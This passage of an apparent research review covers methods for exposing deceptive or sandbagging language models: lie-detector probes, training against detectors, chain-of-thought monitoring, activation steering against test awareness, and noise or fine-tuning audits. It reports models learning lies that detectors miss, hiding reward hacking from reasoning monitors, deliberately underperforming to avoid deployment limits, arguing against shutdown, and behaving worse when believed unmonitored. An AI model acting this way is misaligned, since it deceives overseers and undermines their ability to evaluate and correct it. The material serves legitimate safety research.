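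White-box methods avoid both problems if a model has to represent its secret in order to act on it, as Cywiński and colleagues argued. FAR.AI's team limits this argument to strategic deception. A model might learn to answer "no" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned, without representing the truth. But a model that lies only when it expects not to be caught, and keeps its story consistent across many situations, probably has to represent both the truth and that it is hiding it. If so, the most dangerous lies would be the easiest to detect from activations.

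The team also argues that models would find it harder to hide from a probe than from a text monitor, for two reasons. First, a model uses its internal representations for many purposes, so suppressing one tends to make the model less capable, and learning entirely new ones late in training is difficult. Second, ordinary training rewards a model for its outputs and puts much less pressure on its activations. The team reports that models adapted surprisingly little to evade probes in its own reinforcement learning experiments.

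AISI's results, published three months later, are a serious problem for this view. Fine-tuning on around 2,000 questions per behaviour, plus some ordinary trivia, was enough to weaken the did-you-lie probe, even though nobody was trying to. The information may still have been in the activations, but an auditor needs a probe that can find it. FAR.AI's team accepts that probes may generalise worse than text monitors, because a probe, unlike a language model, starts with no knowledge of the world. The team wants this tested on larger and more varied data.

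The team also suggests using lie detectors in a way that would not depend on what the model chooses to say. An evaluator could ask the model whether it had answered as the user would have wanted if they had full information, fill in "yes" as the model's reply, and check whether the detector flags it as a lie. Nobody knows yet whether detectors work reliably on words the model didn't choose. One reason for doubt, from the work on prefill awareness, is that some models process inserted text differently from their own.

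### Training against a detector

Developers may want to make a model more honest by rewarding it less for statements that a lie detector flags. This gives the model practice with feedback, from which it could learn to be honest or learn which lies the detector misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, another FAR.AI project, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that either can happen.

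Researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one conversation, a company's chatbot has a log showing that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one says everything has been working normally.

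Cundy and Gleave imagined a company with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers can't recognise the lies and prefer them, because good news is pleasant to read. Expensive reviewers can recognise them, but the company can afford to send them only the answers that a lie detector flags. The detector was a linear probe that the researchers had trained on 5% of the data. They represented the reviewers' preferences with three rewards:

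- +2 for a lie that the detector missed
- +1 for the truth
- −1 for a lie that the detector caught

These rewards make it possible to calculate when lying at random would pay. If the detector catches a share *q* of lies, the average reward for a lie is

2(1 − *q*) − *q* = 2 − 3*q*.

This is more than the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if *q* is below one third. A model that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should therefore become honest even if the detector is quite weak.

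The researchers compared two training methods. With *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to each question, a second model estimates the reward for each, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. This lets the model try different lies and learn which ones succeed. With *DPO* (direct preference optimization), the model learns from fixed pairs of answers and never tries any of its own. The table gives three of the results.

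| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly to more than 85% of the model's answers once the detector's sensitivity fell below about 70% to 75%. Lying at random would not have increased reward at that sensitivity, so the model must have learned to produce lies that the detector tended to miss. With DPO, lying increased gradually as sensitivity fell, but stayed below 25% at realistic levels. The contrast between GRPO and DPO fits the difference between information and practice in Rovner's polygraph experiment.

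A third factor was how strongly the training penalised the model for moving away from its original, honest behaviour. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty reduced lying almost to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of the answers were undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave doubt that companies could rely on a strong penalty, because the penalties now used to train reasoning models are getting weaker.

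The detector could still partly distinguish the models that had learned to evade it from honest ones. Most of their lies scored just below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of the lies but raised more false alarms, while the old threshold would have caught almost none.

It is unclear how far these results apply to other models. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and tests on two smaller models showed no clear trend with size. Detectors might be more accurate on larger models, but larger models might also need fewer examples to learn what the detector misses. The researchers always ran the detector on the original model as it read the trained model's answers, so the trained model could evade the detector only by changing its words. The experiment doesn't show whether it could also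 have learned to change its own activations.

Studies of other kinds of monitor have also found that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it while continuing to misbehave. Cundy and Gleave advise developers who train with a lie detector anyway to use one that catches more than 90% of lies, avoid training methods that let the model experiment, and keep another monitor out of training to check the result. The last step is the easiest to follow, but the second monitor stops being independent once developers change the training in response to its results.

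### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

A developer can put a monitor under this kind of pressure without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, meaning unintended shortcuts, to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

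Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features typical of hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that looked for open discussion of shortcuts would have caught about 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the typical features, the number of shortcuts the model didn't openly discuss roughly quadrupled. But someone who counted only mentions would have seen mentions fall by more than half and could easily have concluded that the model was cheating less.

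In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it rests on two runs. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Writing less about shortcuts earned the model more reward, so it didn't need to know that anyone was monitoring it.

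A model that knows somebody reads its reasoning could do the same on purpose only if it has enough control over what it writes there. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little such control. This would help a chain-of-thought judge work even on a model that knew about it, just as involuntary sweating helps a polygraph work on a person who knows they are being tested.

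The protection may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. Better initial training and some design changes also let models solve more problems without writing any reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI considers both measures imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor in this way. Some models may have much more control than average. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test for it didn't exist yet.

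Developers may be able to restore some of a model's monitorability with further training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that helps predict its final answer. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no practice at evading one. It improved monitoring in all three models tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them because of training against a monitor. It also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. However, a consistent cover story could also earn the reward, because it can predict an answer as well as the real reason does.

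## Steering a model's internal activations

Steering changes a model's activations, whereas lie detectors only read them. Evaluators can use it when they suspect that a model behaves well only because it recognises their tests. They suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, rather than making the tests more realistic, and see whether its behaviour changes. The method depends mainly on the model being unable to undo the change. It may also depend on the model not noticing, because a model that detects steering has learned that someone is experimenting on it.

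### How steering works

Steering adds a vector to the activations, usually at a layer in the middle or later part of the model:

*H*′ = *H* + *αv*.

*H* stands for the original activations, *v* is a vector representing a concept, and *α* sets the strength. A positive *α* pushes the model towards the concept and a negative *α* pushes it away.

Researchers usually obtain *v* by contrasting prompts, much as Heidari and colleagues did to build their probe. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), one pair is "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The difference between the activations they produce roughly represents fiction as opposed to reality. Other vectors in the same experiments came from sparse autoencoder features.

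The steering strength is hard to choose because a weak push changes nothing and a strong one makes the model's writing less coherent. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that coherence fell as steering strength increased in both of the very large open-weight models it tested. Anthropic chose its strengths for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by trial and error and excluded garbled transcripts from the results.

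### Suppressing the sense of being in a test

Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented scenarios that offered it a chance to misbehave, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct during a gap in logging. Without steering, more than 80% of the time the model said it suspected a test, and it never misbehaved. Anthropic then suppressed 14 vectors related to tests or fiction, one at a time. Suppressing any of them made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some also led it to misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% without steering.

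Steering might make any model misbehave just by disrupting it, so Anthropic repeated the experiment with ten randomly chosen features. None of them produced misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the content of the vectors mattered, although Anthropic matched the size of the random features only to the other features, not to the vectors from contrasting prompts.

The effect also depended on the test. Suppression led to misbehaviour in one or a few cases across 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and to none in a test about financial crime.

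In 2026, Anthropic used a closer control for Claude Mythos Preview, building random vectors from contrasting sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing test awareness in an early version of the model moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6.

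*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) reports more mixed results from three open-weight reasoning models. Abdelnabi and Salem trained a probe to recognise passages of reasoning about tests, then added the probe's direction to some of the model's weights, or subtracted it, instead of changing the activations directly. For QwQ-32B, steering in one direction lowered the share of answers whose reasoning mentioned an evaluation from 17.7% to 0.8%, and steering in the other raised it to 57.9%. They also gave the models 150 harmful requests, such as forging an academic transcript from a real university. The table shows how often each model complied.

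| Model | Unedited | Test awareness suppressed | Test awareness increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Only Qwen3 became more harmful when the edit suppressed its awareness of tests. The other two models complied with more harmful requests when the edit increased that awareness, perhaps because they treated the requests as exercises without consequences. Some of Qwen3's increase in harmfulness may reflect damage to its ability to refuse, because the suppressing edits were up to five times as strong as the others and the main experiments had no random edits for comparison. However, similar edits made the other two models slightly safer.

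### What the change in behaviour means

An evaluator needs many random vectors as controls to find out how much steering of any kind changes a particular test. The forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* used a vector derived from prompts that said either a program or a human would grade the answers. It reports that the model Qwen3.6-27B misbehaved in 88% of runs of a murder scenario when steered towards automated grading, and in 54% when steered away from it. A random vector of the same size made much less difference, with rates of 72% and 66% in its two directions. In a scenario about leaking information, however, the two vectors made equally large differences, with rates of 88% and 72% for the grading vector and 62% and 78% for the random one.

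Even with good controls, a vector may represent more than the concept it is named for. Anthropic acknowledges that its test-awareness vectors could include some representation of good or bad behaviour, although the contrasting prompts didn't mention either. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz discusses the possibility that checking whether a request is a test is part of how a model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing that check would make the model easier to misuse in the experiment, but the check would still happen in real use. The increase in misuse would then be little evidence of how the model behaves when it classifies a user as real.

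Steering could also understate the effect of test awareness, because a model that stays well behaved under steering may still recognise the test. According to Mowshowitz, steering made Claude Opus 4.6 mention tests less often but had much less effect on its unspoken recognition of them.

These problems limit what an evaluator can learn from a single rate, but steering can still reveal misbehaviour that the ordinary test misses. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) cites work by Hua and colleagues from the same year that also used steering to suppress evaluation awareness. It notes that such tests usually assume the model can't tell that anyone has changed its activations.

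### Whether ordinary models notice

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tested this assumption. Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from seeing the concept in its own output. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. No released Claude model, including Opus 4.1, reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

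Evaluators don't normally tell a model that they are steering it, and Opus 4.1 was much worse at noticing steering without the explanation. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, steering raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers hinted at the injected concept. Random vectors had to be much stronger than the concept vectors before the model reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

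Studies have reached different conclusions about whether open-weight models can detect steering. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. This bias fully explained the model's apparent ability to detect steering. Lindsey had checked Opus 4.1 for the same bias and found none. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) reports that open-weight models detected injections at moderate rates without false alarms. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found that none of eight open-weight models did better than chance at telling whether someone had altered their computation.

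Ferrara set a harder test, which may explain part of the disagreement. He altered several kinds of internal component, then compared the models' answers with the answers they gave after random changes of similar impact, and with the guesses of an observer who saw only the text. He also found that the models contained the information needed for a correct answer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa summarize a similar result from *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026), which used the logit lens and found that signs of detection appeared in the middle of the model and faded in the final layers. If models have the information but don't report it, training might teach them to report it.

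### Training models to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open-weight models to detect concepts injected into their activations. For each of 500 concepts, they recorded the activations for "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average activations for 152 everyday words such as "table" and "chair". They added the resulting vector about two-thirds of the way through the model, at the last token of a question such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?", and trained the model to name the concept in its answer.

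In half of the detection examples, the model only had to name the concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a wrong concept. The rest contained either random noise or no injection, and the correct answer was that nothing was there. The researchers mixed in as many ordinary instructions as detection examples to preserve the models' other abilities. Training took about four hours per model on a single graphics processor.

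They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The table also gives the results of a later test, in which steering pushed five of the models towards a wrong answer to a factual question.

| Model | Injections detected before training | Injections detected after training | Steered to the wrong answer before training | Steered to the wrong answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
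| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Qwen 2.5 32B also named the right concept 71.2% of the time. No model raised a false alarm in the main test, but Gemma did in 4% to 6% of trials in a separate experiment that varied the location of the injection.

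#### Why direction matters

Fonseca Rivera and Africa had predicted from a simple statistical model that detection would depend on both strength and direction. Suppose that activations vary from prompt to prompt in a bell-shaped pattern with covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. For the best possible detector of a known vector *v*, the gap between steered and unsteered activations, measured in standard deviations, is

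*d* = *α*√(*v*<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>*v*).

This is the same effect size *d* that studies of people use. It grows in proportion to the injection's strength, so a detector can go from nearly useless to nearly perfect over a small range of strengths. Gemma detected none of the injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. The formula also gives more weight to directions in which activations normally vary little, because a push stands out more there.

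A detector tuned to one direction should miss steering in another. To test this, the researchers built vectors for the same concepts by other methods and scaled them all to the same size. They compared directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Gemma detected 91% of vectors from a logistic regression probe, which had a similarity of 0.86 to the training vectors. It detected only 1% of vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most. These vectors had a similarity of 0.29 to the training vectors.

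The models had therefore learned to recognise a family of vectors, not tampering in general. The lie detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained had a similar weakness with new kinds of lie. An evaluator could try to avoid detection by building vectors differently, but would first have to confirm that they still steer the model as intended. This seems possible, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues built a vector for "cat" using a version of principal component analysis, and it made a model talk about cats. The evaluator might lose this advantage if someone later trained the model on those vectors too.

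### Detection without resistance

Models trained to detect steering were worse at resisting it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa took 150 factual questions, chose a plausible wrong answer to each, and built a steering vector for that answer. After this training, all five models they tested gave the targeted wrong answer more often, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

They also steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards complying with 100 harmful requests. At the greatest steering strength, the original model complied with 19% and the trained model with 55%. But fine-tuning had already damaged the trained model's safety training, since it complied with 23% even without steering, compared with 1% for the original.

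Fonseca Rivera and Africa give two reasons why a model that detects steering doesn't resist it. One is that the model detects steering and chooses its answer through largely separate computations. In Gemma, they followed the injected vectors from layer to layer and found that vectors for different concepts gradually converged on one shared direction, which the model then reported as an injection. Adding a prediction of this final signal directly at a late layer triggered detection as well as full steering did, while adding the original vector there did not. Nothing in this process subtracts the vector from the activations that determine the answer to a factual question.

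The other reason is that fine-tuning weakened the models. Gemma's score on a general knowledge test fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. A model weakened this much may be easier to steer towards a wrong answer, whether or not it detects the steering.

This makes it hard to say what detection contributed. The paper suggests that learning to detect steering may make a model more susceptible to it, because Gemma detected steering well and lost the most resistance. But Qwen 2.5 32B detected more injections than Gemma and lost only about half as much resistance. Qwen 2.5 7B detected twice as many as Llama 3 8B and lost less than half as much. General damage explains these figures at least as well, since the Qwen models kept more of their other abilities. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a model with the same amount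 of fine-tuning on something unrelated to steering.

The scoring may exaggerate the loss too. Strong steering made the original models write nonsense, which didn't count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent, so they had more chances to state the wrong answer clearly. But on the harmful requests, the strongest steering added 32 percentage points to the trained model's compliance and 18 to the original's, so the trained model's higher starting point doesn't explain the whole difference.

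The result therefore shows that a model can learn to report steering very accurately without gaining any visible protection from it, but not that detecting steering makes a model easier to steer. The work on prefills found a similar gap between noticing and resisting. However, these models hadn't been rewarded for answering correctly under steering, and they weren't asked during the factual test whether they noticed anything. Fonseca Rivera and Africa expect that resistance would need separate training.

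### What a model could do after noticing

Some resistance can appear without such training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain everyday topics while steering it towards unrelated ones. In one run, it began its answer to a probability question by describing body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the mathematics while the steering was still on. It successfully corrected itself in this way in 3.8% of answers, and in 14.8% when the prompt told it to stop if it noticed itself going off topic. It never restarted an answer in 7,892 trials without steering.

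The model probably responded more to its own off-topic text than to the change in its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the same text to an unsteered copy, the copy corrected itself more often than the steered model did. But steered answers stayed on topic much better after a real correction than after an equally long on-topic passage the researchers supplied, so reading sensible text doesn't explain all of the recovery.

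Steering that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested gives the model less to notice, because an answer that treats a scenario as real doesn't look like a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues did not test this kind of steering.

A model that did notice the steering could spoil the test without cancelling the vector. It could refuse the task, write as little as possible, or behave well until the steering stopped. Steering meant to hide a test might also reveal it, because ordinary chatbot users can't change a model's activations. The steering would then be a stronger clue than any flaw in the scenario.

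This would require a combination of abilities that no experiment here tested. The trained models detected familiar kinds of vector when asked to look. In a real test, a model would have to notice the steering unprompted, conclude that it was being tested while the steering suppressed that idea, and act on that conclusion. Developers can avoid giving models practice at detecting steering by keeping steering, and questions about it, out of training.

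## Fine-tuning and noise as ways to expose hidden behaviour

Evaluators can change a model's weights rather than steer its activations, either by adding random noise or by fine-tuning the model on a few examples, and then check whether its behaviour changes. Neither method requires the model to answer truthfully or believe that a scenario is real. Unlike a suspect preparing for an interview, a model has no obvious way to prepare its weights for random noise. Both methods therefore depend mainly on the model being unable to control how the change affects it.

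Much of the research concerns sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on a test and so appears to lack an ability it has. Developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a developer might make a model sandbag to avoid regulation, or a model might do so on its own to avoid restrictions.

### Locking an ability behind a password

Researchers studying hidden abilities need a model whose full ability they can measure. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The difference between a model's scores with and without the password is the ability it hides.

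The researchers then tried to recover that ability without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one subject area often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

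Poor examples worked less well. When the example answers came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but didn't reach its own full ability, no matter how many examples it saw. Evaluators would face this problem with a model that was secretly better than them at the task, because they couldn't write good enough examples.

The locks may also have been unusually easy to remove because the researchers added them to models that were already trained. In a toy task, small models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

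### Adding noise

Noise doesn't require any good answers. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that random changes to the weights should make an honest model worse, but might disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance before they damaged its real abilities. They added noise at 100 strengths, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and calculated an improvement ratio

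*φ* = *m*/*b*,

where *b* is the model's score without noise and *m* is the best score with it. Average ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.29 for sandbagging ones. A simple classifier that used only this ratio was right 96% of the time on models it had not seen.

The largest ratios exaggerate how much ability the noise recovered. The ratio of 10.29 came from a model instructed to answer school science questions wrongly. Since no score can exceed 100%, the model must have scored below 10% without noise. Guessing at random among four options would score 25%, so noise that only turned deliberate mistakes into random guesses would give a ratio above 2.5.

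A more convincing case involved Mistral Large, which had instructions to do its best. In one of the files it read, a developer had written that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It then solved about 67% of 30 school mathematics problems and wrote in its reasoning that it was giving wrong answers to stay below the limit. Two noised versions solved all 30 and didn't mention the incentive.

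In *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) applied noise and fine-tuning to models that misbehaved only when they were unlikely to be caught. They formed 324 pairs, each with one such model and one harmless model, and tried to identify the misbehaving one using only prompts that both answered the same way. Adding noise to the activations identified it in 98% of pairs.

They also compared how quickly the two models learned to misbehave, on the theory that a model with a hidden tendency has less to learn. This identified the model with the hidden tendency in 90% of pairs when they trained only a *LoRA adapter* (low-rank adaptation), a small set of extra weights attached to an otherwise unchanged model. When they trained all the weights, it did so in only 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Both results come from an easier task than most audits, in which the auditor has a single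 model and doesn't know in advance whether there is anything to find.

### The sandbagging audit game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tried these methods against human opponents. In an exercise run by AISI with FAR.AI and Anthropic, a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the five, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers that the red team had built with password locks. Cedar imitated a weaker model on most tasks. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was an unusual indentation in the description of its tools.

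The red team also gave some models distracting habits to make harmless models look suspicious. The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging, before and after the team was allowed to train the models.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises, overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
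| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. It classified only Oak correctly and recommended only Cedar for release. The probes had indicated deception in Cedar, but the team didn't fully trust them, partly because double negatives also triggered them.

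In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune each model on a single correct solution to a test question. This exposed Cedar and made the team less suspicious of Maple, but the team now missed Oak. It judged two of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have averaged two and a half.

The team lost partly because it ran out of time. It never trained Oak on a hacking exercise, and training Oak on other tasks revealed nothing. After the game, the researchers found that one worked example would have raised Oak's score on hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so the example must have done more than remove the sandbagging.

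Harmless models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues concluded that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. If an evaluator only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, they can train every model on the test and use the higher score, but that doesn't reveal whether any of them was hiding something.

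Noise did much worse than in the original experiments. The researchers tried it only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model sandbagged and 1.04 where it didn't. Noise sometimes improved the sandbaggers even after they had received their passwords, so a small improvement was poor evidence of sandbagging. The maximum possible ratio is also lower when a model hides less of its ability. For a model that scores 60% and could score 80%, the maximum is 1.33.

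Random noise affects useful and harmful parts of a model alike. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instead switched off selected *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. They compared the same model under an honest prompt and a prompt that encouraged wrong answers, and chose heads whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads. In all four models tested, switching these off recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random heads, and reduced honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. But the method requires examples of the model trying its best, which an evaluator may not have for a model that sandbags without being prompted to.

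### Recovering a behaviour and teaching a new one

Fine-tuning can also create new behaviour. If an auditor trains a harmless model on enough insults, it will insult people. To use fine-tuning as evidence, the auditor has to distinguish a tendency the model already had from one it has just learned.

Bringing out an ability a model already has should take a smaller change than teaching it a new one. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues limited fine-tuning to a set number of randomly chosen parameters. They found that training 10 to 100 parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands could recover 95%. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that a few bits in one example can bring out much of an existing ability.

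Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied this idea to behaviour. The auditor collects examples of a suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them, usually for 100 steps, while allowing only a random fraction *p* of the trainable parameters to change. A judge model then scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. The auditor repeats the training with all the parameters and calculates

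*R* = *e*<sub>*p*</sub> / *e*<sub>100%</sub>,

where *e* is the judge's score. An *R* of 0.5 means that the limited training produced half as much of the behaviour as the full training. To interpret it, the auditor also needs a comparison, either the same examples on a model without the behaviour or examples of other behaviours on the same model.

If very few parameters are trained, no model learns anything from the examples, so *R* is close to zero whether or not the behaviour was already there. If all of them are trained, *R* is 1 for every model by definition, and even a harmless model learns the behaviour. *R* can differ between models only when the fraction of parameters trained is large enough to bring out an existing tendency but too small to create a new one. This probably also explains why Clymer and colleagues did better with a small adapter than with full fine-tuning.

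#### Models with planted behaviours

Kane and colleagues first built five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved only when told in its system prompt that nobody would review its answers. Depending on the pair, it endorsed flawed reasoning, left out obvious risks, did only part of a task, argued against its own shutdown, or recommended harmful quick fixes. The other model, a control, was trained on the same prompts but always behaved well.

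The researchers first tried ten prompting attacks, half of them prefills and half requests to play another character, but couldn't distinguish the models with the hidden behaviour from their controls. They then fine-tuned every model on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, without the system prompt that triggered it. When they trained 5% of the parameters, the model that already had the behaviour showed more of it than its control in all five pairs, so the auditor didn't need to know the trigger.

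They also trained each of the five models on all five sets of examples. With 5% of the parameters, four of the models learned their own hidden behaviour almost as fully as with unrestricted training, but not the other models' behaviours. The fifth model's hidden behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished. None of the models learned this well with so few parameters, perhaps because it involves working through a list and stopping early rather than writing ordinary prose.

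The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they were based on. These models had been adversarially trained not to confess, which suggests that such training doesn't prevent fine-tuning from exposing a hidden behaviour. The fine-tuning examples only had to be related to the behaviour. For a model that opposed AI regulation, for instance, they dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid releases. But the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly compared with Qwen3-14B, so the result may not hold for models with subtler behaviour.

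#### Behaviours that nobody planted

Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress in long conversations. Training 15% to 25% of the parameters in a LoRA adapter brought this out almost as fully as training the whole adapter, but was less effective in two other models of similar size. Gemma also needed fewer trained parameters to learn to express distress than to learn to answer in Greek or fill its answers with references to birds.

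Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. A large automated search had found prompts that triggered this, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. At 5% of the adapter's parameters, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

A hidden tendency may not explain all of this difference. Developers usually train models not to abuse users or recommend drugs, which alone may make those behaviours harder to learn. Dividing by the score from full training doesn't correct for this, because two behaviours can reach the same final score but need very different amounts of training. The comparison between Gemma and other models is stronger here because all of them learned the same behaviour.

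#### What an auditor would need

Limited-parameter fine-tuning requires the auditor to guess the behaviour before looking for it, and to have a set of examples for every suspicion. With AuditBench, by contrast, an investigator can start a conversation without knowing what to expect. Fine-tuning also doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour, so after a positive result the auditor still has to find out when the model would misbehave.

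Choosing the fraction is also difficult, because the best one varied between models and behaviours, from 3–10% for most of the planted behaviours to 10–50% for unfinished tasks. An auditor who tries eight fractions and reports the largest difference will sometimes find a large one by chance. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour, or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method is promising for checking a specific suspicion, but there is no basis yet for treating a low *R* as proof that a model has no hidden behaviour.

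### Fine-tuning a model to believe it is unobserved

Some methods that change the weights still depend on what the model knows. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented documents to make them believe, falsely, that nobody was monitoring them. A model with this belief could still recognise the scenario as a test, but it should have less reason to behave well in it.

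In one scenario, Kimi K2.6 sold subscriptions under instructions to pursue sales secretly and only when nobody would find out. When a notice said that monitoring was off, the model hid unfavourable cancellation terms from the customer in only 11% of runs. In most of the other runs, it suspected a trap and disclosed the terms. After training on documents that made the notice credible, it hid the terms in 90% of runs. The same training raised the rate only from 3% to 14% when there was no notice, so most of the increase depended on the false belief that monitoring was off.

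Results from a model that only follows such instructions are weak evidence about a model with its own aims. Haroen and colleagues therefore also tested a version of GPT OSS 120B that had learned through fine-tuning to seek reward. Its misbehaviour rose from 9% to 33% when it was told that monitoring was off, and stayed very low otherwise. The same procedure had no such effect on ordinary GPT OSS 120B, and documents on an unrelated subject did not significantly increase misbehaviour.

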